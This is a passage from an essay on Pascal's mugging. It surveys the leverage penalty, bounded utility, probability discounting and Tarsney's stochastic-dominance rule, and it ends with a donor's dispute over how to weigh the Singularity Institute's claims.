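The weak step is the assumption that f never rises. Suppose you give a probability of 1/2 to saving 10 beings, 1/4 to 100, 1/8 to 1,000 and so on, and nothing to the numbers in between. These probabilities sum to one, but multiplying each by its number of beings gives 5, 25, 125 and so on, so the larger promises have higher expected value. You could instead use the probability of saving at least N beings, which can never rise as N grows. But in this example it only halves each time N becomes ten times larger, which is too slow to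 offset the growth in N.

A complexity prior is uneven in the same way. One reply to the post pointed out that 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short program and almost all numbers of similar size don't, so it gets a far higher probability than they do. Another participant answered that a round number should make you more suspicious, because the number of beings who suffer in a universe is a by-product of its laws and would hardly ever be round, whereas people who invent numbers usually choose round ones. That would be a good answer if the mugger were reporting a number he had discovered. But someone who can kill as many people as he likes might pick a round number for the same reason a liar would, just as a large company is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 than for $945,234,567.

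### Few people can have so much influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If your five dollars will save N people, then those N people exist and they all depend on you. Even if enormous populations are fairly likely, very few people in them can be someone everyone else depends on.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose that any event can have at most ten people who are, in a loose sense, solely responsible for it, and that at most ten events can decide how a given person's life goes. Then at most 100 people can control any one person's fate. If some people each control the fates of X others, there can be at most 100 such people for every X people in the population. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them, however large the population is.

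The leverage penalty makes the prior probability of the mugger's claim fall as 1/V, where V is the number of people at stake, whether or not that number has a short description. The mugger can add as many Knuth up-arrows to the number as he likes, but each one reduces the chance that you control those people's fate by the same factor as it increases the number of people. The argument doesn't depend on what the mugger is like or on a wish to keep the five dollars.

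Hanson's limit has gaps. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal extra days of his own life, so there are no other people to count. You could count moments of life instead, since few moments can determine what happens in a vast number of others, but that wouldn't cover a promise of a single moment of unimaginably intense happiness. Another gap appears when the effect on each person is small. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a Matrix Lord who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another and makes an offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, you aren't especially unlikely to be one of them. The limit doesn't help here, because no one's fate depends on a speck of dust, yet a googolplex of specks adds up to a great deal of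 harm.

Even where the penalty applies, it may not be enough. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, you give an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Your five dollars then saves one life in expectation, which is an excellent bargain. If the mugger instead offers to save one five-hundredth as many people for one cent, your probability is 500 times higher, so the cent also saves one expected life. If you add up all the offers that someone might make, each possible number of people contributes one expected life, so the total has no limit. De Blanc proved that this kind of failure occurs for a broad class of priors. Yudkowsky therefore recommends adding a complexity penalty to the leverage penalty.

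### The listener nobody can convince

A penalty this severe creates the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky called "Pascal's Muggle" after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Suppose a man in shabby clothes offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because you put the probability at about 1 in a googolplex. His clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. When he asks again, you still refuse, because even this evidence leaves the probability far too small.

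If your prior for the mugger's promise to save a googolplex people is about 1 in a googolplex, you are right to keep doubting it. You would need about a googol bits of evidence to change your mind, and no human experience contains that many. The chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random to produce whatever he shows you will always be higher than 1 in a googolplex. He could convince you that he is a Matrix Lord, but not that he will save a googolplex people if you pay him.

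Yudkowsky's next scene is more worrying because nobody in it has a reason to lie. A few days later, you are at work in a physics institute when a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. You calculate that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so people alive today can affect a googolplex lives. Yudkowsky thinks your own share of that influence isn't negligible, because only about a hundred billion people have ever lived and each of us must have at least a one in ten trillion share in what happens. If bigger promises deserve less belief, you would therefore have to tell your colleague that her equations are wrong, no matter how well they fit the data.

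Distrusting a stranger who wants money is reasonable, but a prior is clearly too strong if it can outweigh any amount of good evidence for a physical theory because of what our descendants might do with that theory.

### Evidence that you live on Earth

The penalty is much easier to overcome when the numbers are merely astronomical. Yudkowsky shows this by applying the penalty to our own position. If we take appearances at face value, there are no aliens, and the galaxies our descendants could reach contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He very loosely treats this as room for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Whether those centuries are ever lived depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have existed so far, each for no more than a century or so. If we again allow ten decisive events per life, the prior probability of belonging to a group with that much influence is about 10 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

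To reach even odds from there you need about 226 bits of evidence, because 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸. That isn't much evidence. If you toss a coin 226 times and write down the results, you will believe you got a sequence that was just as improbable beforehand. Your eyes send your brain roughly a million bits a second, and hardly any of the creatures in a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries would see what you see when you look around your room. Perhaps most experiences like yours occur in simulations that our descendants run of their ancestors. That would reduce your influence, but the leverage penalty doesn't require you to believe it when the stakes are this small.

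The example matters for experts' warnings because warnings about human extinction also imply that people alive now are in an extraordinary position. Yudkowsky argues that most of the improbability lies in being an early inhabitant of Earth at all. Suppose that 10,000 people make major contributions to a project that ends up saving the future. Being one of them is only 10⁷ times less probable than being one of the 10¹¹ humans, which adds about 23 bits of improbability. He thinks that the experience of making a donation could easily provide enough evidence to overcome this. That experience shows that you are a donor, but not that the project will succeed, which a non-expert cannot check. The leverage penalty gives no good reason to dismiss the expert, but the evidence that overcomes it is mostly evidence that you are an early inhabitant of Earth.

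### Paying for the evidence

Yudkowsky later noticed that a listener can share the Muggle's beliefs and still pay the mugger. Suppose she gives an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and then sees the sky open. That morning, she would have put the chance of seeing this below one in a billion. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of a billion, her probability that the offer is real rises to a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3. She is still virtually certain that the mugger is lying, but multiplying this tiny probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so she pays.

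If the mugger had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 lives, she would still have calculated a billion. She responds only to the evidence he shows her, roughly as a sensible person would, so naming a larger number doesn't help him.

This result depends on using the leverage penalty alone. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe and she also applies the complexity penalty that Yudkowsky recommends, the same evidence leaves an expected value of only about 10⁻⁹¹ lives, and she again ignores the hole in the sky. To change her mind, the mugger would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 10¹⁰⁰, and she ought to suspect that she was hallucinating long before the evidence became that strong. The complexity penalty stops her from paying for words alone, but it also makes her almost as hard to convince as the Muggle.

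### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky himself found the reasoning "overly clever." He was uneasy about a listener who hands over five dollars while claiming that the chance it does any good is a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his old prior had been wrong instead of updating from it. He would then pay the five dollars and listen carefully to what the mugger said about estimating probabilities. People with accurate priors should almost never see strong evidence for something they had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so anyone who does should question the estimate as well as the evidence.

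The mugger has a good answer to this. He points out that Yudkowsky would take the offer seriously if the sky opened. Yudkowsky generously estimates that a century of experience could supply a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power 10²⁶. Anyone such evidence could persuade must therefore already give the story a probability of at least about 1 in 10 to the power 10²⁶. Multiplying even that tiny probability by 3↑↑↑3 still gives an enormous number.

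Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is incoherent and blames his limited computing power. He compares himself to someone who gives a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then sees a lemma that makes the proof obvious and gives the theorem and lemma together a 90% chance. Those estimates are inconsistent, because two claims together can't be more probable than either alone. Similarly, he would revise his prior if he saw the evidence, but not just because someone asks him to imagine it.

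This is the least convincing part of his proposal. The person in his comparison hasn't thought of the lemma until someone shows it to her, whereas Yudkowsky has already imagined the sky opening and worked out how he would react, so lack of computing power doesn't prevent him from using the result. It is also easy to test whether anybody really holds such low probabilities. Suppose that after opening the sky the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, a certain outsider will win next week's election. Many people would at least look up the odds, but a listener who gave his story a probability of a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip.

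Yudkowsky still couldn't think of a better prior for an AI. He first called the problem "semi-open," then changed this to "wide-open."

### Changing the policy instead of the probability

Some critics agree with refusing the mugger before the sky opens and paying him afterwards, but they don't want to pretend to believe in odds of 1 in a googolplex. They think the leverage penalty distorts our beliefs to correct a fault in how we make decisions. They would instead adopt a policy of not paying for words alone. Robbers carry guns because people pay robbers who have guns, and if people also paid anyone who named a large enough number, strangers would start naming large numbers. Once the sky has opened, the mugger obviously has easier ways to get five dollars, so he has little to gain by lying.

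This is good practical advice, and some of it applies to experts. You can reasonably care more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if you can check the calculation behind the figure, but not if somebody made it up. But the advice doesn't solve the problem that the mugger poses for the expected-value rule. The harm done by attracting liars is limited, and a googolplex of lives outweighs it unless the probability that the mugger is honest is already about as small as the leverage penalty would make it.

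Alex Mennen, another critic, takes the idea of choosing a policy further in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. Mennen imagines a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, where a real Matrix Lord approaches one copy and will kill the rest if that copy doesn't pay. A policy of paying would save them all. Mennen compares this with a far more likely world that has the same number of copies but no Matrix Lord, where perhaps one copy in ten billion meets an impostor and loses five dollars by paying. The number of copies cancels out, and refusing is the better policy. This is probably the strongest argument for a leverage penalty, because it gets the same result without assuming an absurdly low probability.

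Mennen then adds a larger world, containing (3↑↑↑3)² copies of you. In this world, 3↑↑↑3 of the copies each meet a real Matrix Lord who controls the fates of 3↑↑↑3 others, and nobody meets an impostor. Paying is now the better policy, until someone adds an equally large world that has only impostors. This can continue forever, and Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles on a value. The argument for the penalty sets no limit on how many people there might be, so the expected values might not exist. Mennen blames the assumption that twice as many lives are always twice as valuable, and would rather limit the values than reduce the probabilities.

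### Is the penalty any more dogmatic than Occam's razor?

One can also defend the penalty without deriving it from anything. Philosophers tend to call this solution "dogmatic" because it requires extreme confidence, before seeing any evidence, that nobody can offer you such enormous stakes. The usual complaint is that we should work out what is true before deciding what to do, but the dogmatist chooses her beliefs because she dislikes what the alternatives would require of her.

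Her best reply is that everybody does something similar to learn from experience. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, you should still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, because 99 heads followed by a head was as likely as 99 heads followed by a tail. To expect another head, you must have started with a preference for simple patterns. You can't justify that preference by pointing out that it has worked so far, since that argument already relies on it. If we can adopt Occam's razor because we could not learn without it, perhaps we can adopt the leverage penalty because we could not make sensible decisions without it.

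The comparison weakens the complaint that dogmatism is mere wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that the leverage penalty is the right dogma. Many other starting assumptions would allow us to learn, including some very strange ones, so usefulness alone doesn't single out Occam's razor. Usefulness is even less decisive for the leverage penalty, because a limit on value or a threshold for small probabilities would also stop the mugger.

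A dogmatist can still act on a long shot if someone gives her a good reason to think that a project has a small chance of doing enormous good. But she rejects the argument that she should pay merely because she can't rule out an enormous benefit, which is the only argument the mugger has.

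## The views that cap value or ignore the smallest chances

You can also refuse the mugger by keeping Pascal's estimate of a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he is honest and changing the decision rule. Some philosophers cap utility, so that no promise can be large enough to make up for so small a chance. Others ignore probabilities as small as Pascal's. Both are forms of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Christian Tarsney instead replaces the expected-value rule with a much weaker one.

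### How a ceiling stops the mugger

Utility is bounded if no outcome is worth more than some fixed number M or less than −M. An offer with probability p is then worth at most p × M, however much the mugger promises. If his price is c, he can succeed only when p is greater than c/M.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example. Someone enjoys each of the first 32 tablespoons of chocolate ice cream equally, and none after that. He is offered a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 tablespoons and so on. Each of the first five possible prizes adds one unit to the expected value. Larger prizes are worth no more to him, but their probability keeps halving, so they add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The total is 6 units instead of infinity.

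Utility can also approach a ceiling gradually. Suppose N happy days have a utility of N × M/(N + M), where M is the ceiling. This is close to N when N is much smaller than M, and approaches M as N grows. With a ceiling of 1 million, 1,000 days are worth 999 and a billion days are worth about 999,001. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's mugger, using Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth 1 in every column.

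| Happy days promised | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10¹⁸ | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0.99 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁸ (the mugger's final offer) | 100 | 50 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The lower ceiling, a million days, is far too low for moral decisions, though it is more than 2,700 years and might seem generous to a man thinking about his own life. If the eight billion people now alive each have 10,000 good days ahead of them, the total is 8 × 10¹³ days, and the ceiling has to be well above that for saving all of them to be about twice as good as saving half. A ceiling of 10¹⁸ is high enough, but it also lets Bostrom's mugger win, because his final offer is then worth 50 times the wallet.

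A ceiling on value stops the mugger from raising his offer forever, but an offer below the ceiling can still succeed. Even with a ceiling of 1 million, Pascal should hand over the wallet if he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep a promise of 2,000 days.

Less drastic changes, such as making each extra day worth less than the one before, don't stop the mugger. Suppose the utility of a number of days is the number of zeros in it, so that 10¹⁸ days are worth only 18. He can then promise a number of days written as 1 followed by 10¹⁸ zeros, which has an expected value of 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same trick to restore an infinite expected value to the St Petersburg game.

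Some kinds of risk aversion fail for a similar reason. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives less weight to the probability of the better outcomes. If Pascal squares his probability, it becomes 10⁻³², and the mugger needs to promise only 10³⁴ days to make the offer worth 100 days. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, even extreme risk aversion of this kind can still lead you to accept long shots unless utility also has a ceiling.

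### When the sum has no answer

A ceiling also guarantees that expected values exist. De Blanc's 2007 theorem shows why this matters for anyone using a complexity prior. He imagines an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent has tried a few inputs and is considering a new one. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, and each has a positive probability. The probabilities may be uncomputable, but some algorithm must be able to compute a positive lower bound for each one. Complexity priors satisfy this condition.

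The proof uses a sequence that grows faster than any program can keep up with:

1. Number all the programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n gives for the new input.
2. No computable function f can stay above B forever. If one did, you could write a program that looks up its own number, calculates f of that number and outputs something larger. B would then be above f at that point. The full argument shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
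3. For each record-breaking output, construct a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen and gives at least that much utility for the new input. This is possible because utility has no limit.
4. The minimum probabilities of these hypotheses shrink at a computable rate. The utilities grow with B, so infinitely often the utility is greater than one divided by the probability.
5. Each time this happens, the hypothesis adds at least 1 to the expected-value sum, or subtracts at least 1 if the utility is negative. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a value.

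Expected values always converge when the utility function is bounded. De Blanc concludes that, with these priors, a computable utility function must be bounded to give every action a definite expected value. Without a bound, neither paying nor refusing has a definite expected value, so the expected-value rule does not imply that Pascal should pay. His actions would lack definite expected values even if the mugger had never spoken.

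De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected value of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If its utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected value is undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because it eliminates the hypotheses that don't fit and makes the rest no less probable. Enough hypotheses always remain to repeat the proof.

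De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, but he lists others. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. It could also care about the world itself, whereas his proof assumes that it cares only about its perceptions. He compares that to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The combined penalty that Yudkowsky recommends also avoids the problem. The leverage penalty cancels the number of lives in each hypothesis, leaving only its complexity prior, and those priors add up to no more than one. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to change something, but not necessarily the utility function.

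Wilkinson finds the same difficulty without a prior over all possible programs, so it remains even if nobody reasons with such a prior. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, he argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no expected value. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no expected value because its positive outcomes contribute infinity and its negative outcomes contribute minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. If we compare options only by expected value, no real option is then better than any other. Wilkinson would rather extend expected-value theory to cover such distributions than cap value.

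### What the ceiling costs

Near the ceiling, even enormous differences in the number of lives saved hardly change the utility. If the ceiling is again 1 million, but we count lives instead of days, saving 99 million people has a utility of 990,000. Doing that for certain is better than a 98% chance of saving any number of people, however large, because that chance has an expected utility below 980,000.

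*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) makes this look worse with an example taken from Beckstead and Thomas. You choose between two options and then toss a coin. With the first option, heads creates a very large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. With the second, heads creates a far larger number of happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the value of the lives is close enough to the ceiling in both cases, the first option is better because it risks one fewer headache. With a floor on utility, one extra lollipop can likewise make up for an equal chance of a vast number of additional miserable lives.

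The ceiling can even favour a smaller chance of a smaller good. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the past contained a billion happy lives and a 40% chance that it contained none. One option creates another billion lives if the past contained a billion, and the other creates 1,000 lives if it contained none. With a ceiling of 1 million units of utility, a second billion lives adds only about 500 units, while the first thousand lives add 999. The expected gains are about 300 and 400, so maximising expected utility means choosing the 40% chance of 1,000 lives over the 60% chance of a billion.

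Kosonen also shows that a ceiling on total well-being can recommend options that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose 100 million people can either each have one extra happy year for certain, or have a single coin toss decide whether they all get three years or none. The toss gives each person 1.5 years on average, so it is better for everyone if they are neutral about risk. But if total utility has a ceiling of 1 million, the utilities of 100 million and 300 million years are both close to it. The certain year has a utility of about 990,000 and the toss only about 498,000, so the ceiling favors the certain year.

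Defenders of bounded utility have some good replies. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected-utility theory imply a bound, so bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory. Without a bound, you could construct a St Petersburg game with infinite value, and even the smallest chance of playing it would be better than any sure good. One of the axioms rules that out. Defenders can also say that the billionth life is worth as much as the first, and that the bound reflects caution about risk rather than the value of lives. This makes the view sound less callous, but the view still recommends the same choices.

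They can also raise the ceiling until no decision we face comes near it. That would remove most of the odd results in practice, but it would also help the mugger, as the table shows. No single height works for every case, because the ceiling has to be high enough for us to take large numbers of lives seriously and low enough to make the mugger's probability negligible.

Bounded utility has a less obvious problem when the outcome is already in doubt. It doesn't necessarily limit the weight of a tiny shift in probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one. Tarsney shows this in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, where he compares such a shift with a sure improvement. A vote in a close election has this effect, since your candidate might win or lose without you.

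Capping value can even increase the weight of tiny probabilities. Suppose the future will contain either a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones, each with a substantial probability, and utility has a ceiling of 1 million and a floor of minus 1 million. Adding a million happy lives whatever happens raises expected utility by about one millionth, because both futures are already so close to the limits. Moving one trillionth of the probability from the bad future to the good one raises it by about two millionths, so someone with this utility function should give up the million lives for that shift. Without the limits, the shift would be worth only two lives, and she should choose the million lives instead.

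### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Probability discounting leaves utility unlimited and treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in a 1714 letter about the St Petersburg game, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected." Its best-known modern defender, Monton (2019), argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door."

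Kosonen collects some proposals for where to put the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, and reasonable men of that age ignored it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

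Monton's threshold only just protects Bostrom's Pascal. Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold, so he can keep his wallet whatever number the mugger names. But he gave the magic powers a probability of 1 in a quadrillion. If he had also been sure that anyone with such powers would keep his word, the promise's probability would have been above the threshold. The final offer would then have been worth 1,000 Utils, and he should have paid.

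It is hard to believe that so much could depend on a factor of ten between two numbers that Pascal more or less made up. When a chance is just above the threshold, a discounter is as willing as any fanatic to trade a sure good for a large enough prize. A higher threshold would exclude more muggers, but Condorcet's would also let you ignore a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help a little. It would at least remove the sudden jump, but discounters would still have to accept some long shots that seem just as bad as the ones they reject.

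### How to count an outcome

You can't apply a probability threshold to outcomes until you know what counts as one outcome. Suppose the devil offers you a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Counted as one outcome, those years have a probability of 1/2. But there are countless ways to spend them, and if you list these in enough detail, each one's probability falls below the threshold, however low it is. You would then ignore all of them and see no reason to accept. Listing only how long you might live doesn't avoid the problem, because if a machine chooses that length at random from a continuous range, every exact length has a probability of zero.

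One repair is to count outcomes with equal utility as a single outcome. This deals with the different ways to spend ten equally good years, but not with a continuous range of lengths. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better repair, tail discounting. You arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. How finely you describe the outcomes no longer matters, because you use the total probability of doing at least that well or at least that badly. The mugger's prize falls in the top slice, so Pascal can ignore it.

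Without the tie-breaking rule, you would be indifferent between a worthless lottery ticket and a free ticket with a minute chance of winning. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes similar problems for views that exclude improbable states of the world altogether. Someone who holds such a view is indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one is much more likely or its result would be far worse. She also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds. Tail discounting avoids the simplest of these problems, though Kosonen shows that people who follow it can be led to pay for something they could have kept for free.

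Tail discounting also has the weakness that Tarsney found in bounded utility. It ignores tiny probabilities at the two ends of the range but gives full weight to tiny shifts in the middle. Suppose Pascal already has an even chance of getting 10¹⁸ happy days from another source, and the mugger can raise that chance by one in 10 quadrillion. The increase is worth 100 Utils and none of it falls at the ignored ends, so under tail discounting Pascal should pay. Whether he can ignore a one in 10 quadrillion chance therefore depends on what else might happen to him.

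Another version of discounting sets aside possibilities you know to be false, rather than those below a probability threshold, and maximises expected value over the rest. Pascal surely knows that the man in the alley won't deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days, and most people would explain refusing him in roughly this way. But it is unclear whether you can ever know that something is false just because it is improbable. Many philosophers deny that you know your lottery ticket will lose, even when the odds against it are enormous.

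### Small risks that add up

Probabilities too small to matter to each person can add up to a large one for a group. In an example of Kosonen's, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air, which gives a crowd of 800,000 people a few seconds of excitement. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by the falling bullet. Under Condorcet's threshold, everyone can ignore that risk and be glad of the excitement, even though there is an 80% chance that the bullet hits someone.

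The same thing can happen with benefits. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. If there are a million systems and each has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is over 99% if all are tried. But an operator who ignores chances below Condorcet's threshold would see no point in trying, and if every operator reasons this way, the asteroid hits.

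The best reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single act. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses the example of seatbelts. Your risk of dying on any one drive is tiny, but your lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. You can therefore adopt a policy of always wearing a seatbelt to reduce that larger risk, without caring about one-in-a-million chances in general. This is a sensible description of how people think about seatbelts.

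But someone has to decide which acts belong to the same policy. If the operators count each other's efforts as part of one policy, each should try to stop the asteroid when there are a million systems and give up when there is only one, although her own chance of success is the same in both cases. What she should do then depends on the choices other people face, even distant people she can't affect. Grouping acts into policies can also support paying the mugger. Suppose Pascal expects to meet six Operators of the Seventh Dimension in his life, and each has an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine. The chance that at least one is genuine is about 6 in 10 quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold, so a policy of paying all six would be worthwhile. Pascal could answer that the chances aren't independent, since they all depend on whether there is a Seventh Dimension. That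 answer gives him a reason to refuse this mugger, but it doesn't justify ignoring small chances that really are independent.

### Tarsney's weaker rule

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to find a threshold that doesn't need choosing. He starts from stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value and is the principle behind Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket dominates because both give the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the tails ticket can win $2.

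Tarsney proposes that the only requirement is not to choose a dominated option. Under this rule alone, Pascal may either keep his wallet or pay. Neither option dominates, because keeping the wallet gives him a better chance of at least one more happy day, while paying gives him a better chance of 10¹⁸ more.

The rule seems far too weak for ordinary decisions. It would let you choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that our choices are only a small part of what determines how good the world is. If you care about the total value in the world, and you are very uncertain how much of it exists regardless of your choice, many more options become dominated.

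Suppose you can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one. For any total number of lives, success brings the world up to that total in two cases, where it would otherwise have fallen short by one life or by two. Failure takes the world below that total in one case, where it would otherwise have reached it exactly. If you are so uncertain how many lives there would be if you did nothing that neighbouring totals are almost equally probable, the two cases are together more probable than the one. If this is true for every total, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and you have to take it.

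Tarsney calculates how close this comes to the expected-value rule. He assumes you are 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of some middle figure, which is very little uncertainty for someone who cares about the whole world. He considers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving some lives. The table shows how large that smaller chance must be.

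| If it succeeds, the gamble saves | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules give nearly the same result for the ordinary gamble, but the chance in the long shot has to be 12 times higher before you are required to take it.

In Wilkinson's choice between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of a vast prize, the size of the prize stops mattering once it is big enough to make up any likely shortfall from a given total. The choice then depends on whether your chance of winning is larger than the chance that the world is exactly one life short of that total, the only case in which the sure life makes up the shortfall. The chance of being exactly one life short is roughly one divided by the width of your uncertainty. Tarsney thinks that width should be at least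 a billion lives, so you may be required to take a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomical prize. A chance of 1 in 10³⁰ would almost certainly remain optional, however large the prize.

This threshold is more principled than Condorcet's because it comes from your uncertainty instead of from which risks people worry about. But greater uncertainty lowers the threshold, so Pascal may be unable to refuse. If he cares only about his own happy days, his uncertainty covers a range of tens of thousands of days, and he can safely refuse. If he cares about everyone's, the range depends on how unsure he is about the number of happy days in the universe. Being unsure whether it holds a hundred more planets like ours would make the range about 10¹⁶ days. At roughly that point, he would have to accept a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 10¹⁸ happy days.

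Tarsney accepts results like this. He thinks the case for stochastic dominance is far stronger than our intuitions about long shots, so if some long shots turn out to be dominant, we have discovered a better argument for taking them. His position is consistent, but his rule does not guarantee an escape from the mugger.

Putting a ceiling on utility doesn't easily avoid the result either. If an option stochastically dominates another in total value, it has a higher expected utility on any scale, bounded or not, that always rises with total value. The ceilings in the earlier table protected Pascal because he counted only the extra days he stood to gain. If he applies the ceiling to all the value in the world, and his uncertainty is broad enough, he has to pay. Tail discounting also respects stochastic dominance, so it doesn't protect him in these cases.

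How much this matters depends on the shape of our uncertainty as well as its width. The probability of extreme totals must not fall too quickly. Tarsney's main evidence is that nobody knows how big the universe is. The observable part has between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, and the rest has no known limit. On one prior that cosmologists use for finite universes, a universe at least a thousand times larger is only about a hundred times less probable. He adds that giving some credence to a distribution of the right shape is enough, because it will dominate the extremes of your overall estimate. The most serious difficulty is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it isn't clear how anything could add value to it. Tarsney says little about this, except that infinite worlds cause at least as much trouble for expected value.

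Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to say that neither of two options is more rational whenever neither dominates, and would use stochastic dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Tarsney can reply that he wants to leave some choices open, because most people think nobody should have to take a very long shot, not that taking one is irrational. This seems right for a chance of 1 in 10³⁰. It is less convincing for someone with little background uncertainty, whom the rule would still allow to choose the 51% chance of saving 10 people. Using the rule only as a backup would avoid that result, but it would also bring back the problem of the mugger, because his offer has a definite expected value.

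## The view that claims you cannot check should barely move you

All of these rules require a probability. In 2010 a donor to the Singularity Institute (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked, complained in a post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* that outsiders had no good way to estimate one. The post drew more than 500 comments.

### A donor's complaint

The donor, a self-described non-expert, could follow many of the Institute's arguments but could not judge how much to believe them. The arguments depended on estimates built on other estimates, such as how likely superhuman AI was and how quickly it could improve itself. The donor called this "a castle in the air," because arguments can be consistent with each other and still be false. Nobody outside the Institute seemed to have examined them critically, and other well-informed people seemed unworried. The donor asked why Robin Hanson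 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky weren't doing everything they could to warn people if the danger was real.

Yudkowsky replied that donors should multiply the value of each option by the probability that the claims behind it are true, then give to whichever has the highest expected value for the next dollar. That probability should account for any difficulty in judging the claims. Avoiding a bet only because its odds are unclear is a bias called ambiguity aversion, and it leads to inconsistent choices. He thought the experts were silent because good reasoning was rare and scientists gained no prestige from reviewing long arguments by outsiders.

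The donor asked, "Where are the formulas?" If someone announced that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, you would want to hear from experts with no connection to him. It wouldn't be enough for him to ask whether you had better data, as Yudkowsky had done. The donor agreed that dividing donations can be wasteful, as when you have a hundred babies and only enough food for ten, but the question was whether the babies were real or puppets.

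Yudkowsky is right that you can't avoid the problem by suspending judgment, since keeping your money is also a choice. But his rule applies only once you have a probability. A non-expert who tries to factor in her doubts still doesn't know how far they should lower that probability.

### Why a rough estimate should count for less

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered an answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to calculating expected value from guesses and then treating the result as the true expected value, though he doesn't object to maximising expected value.

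Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a formula that would rank them the same way. It added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under this formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 would score about 4.70.

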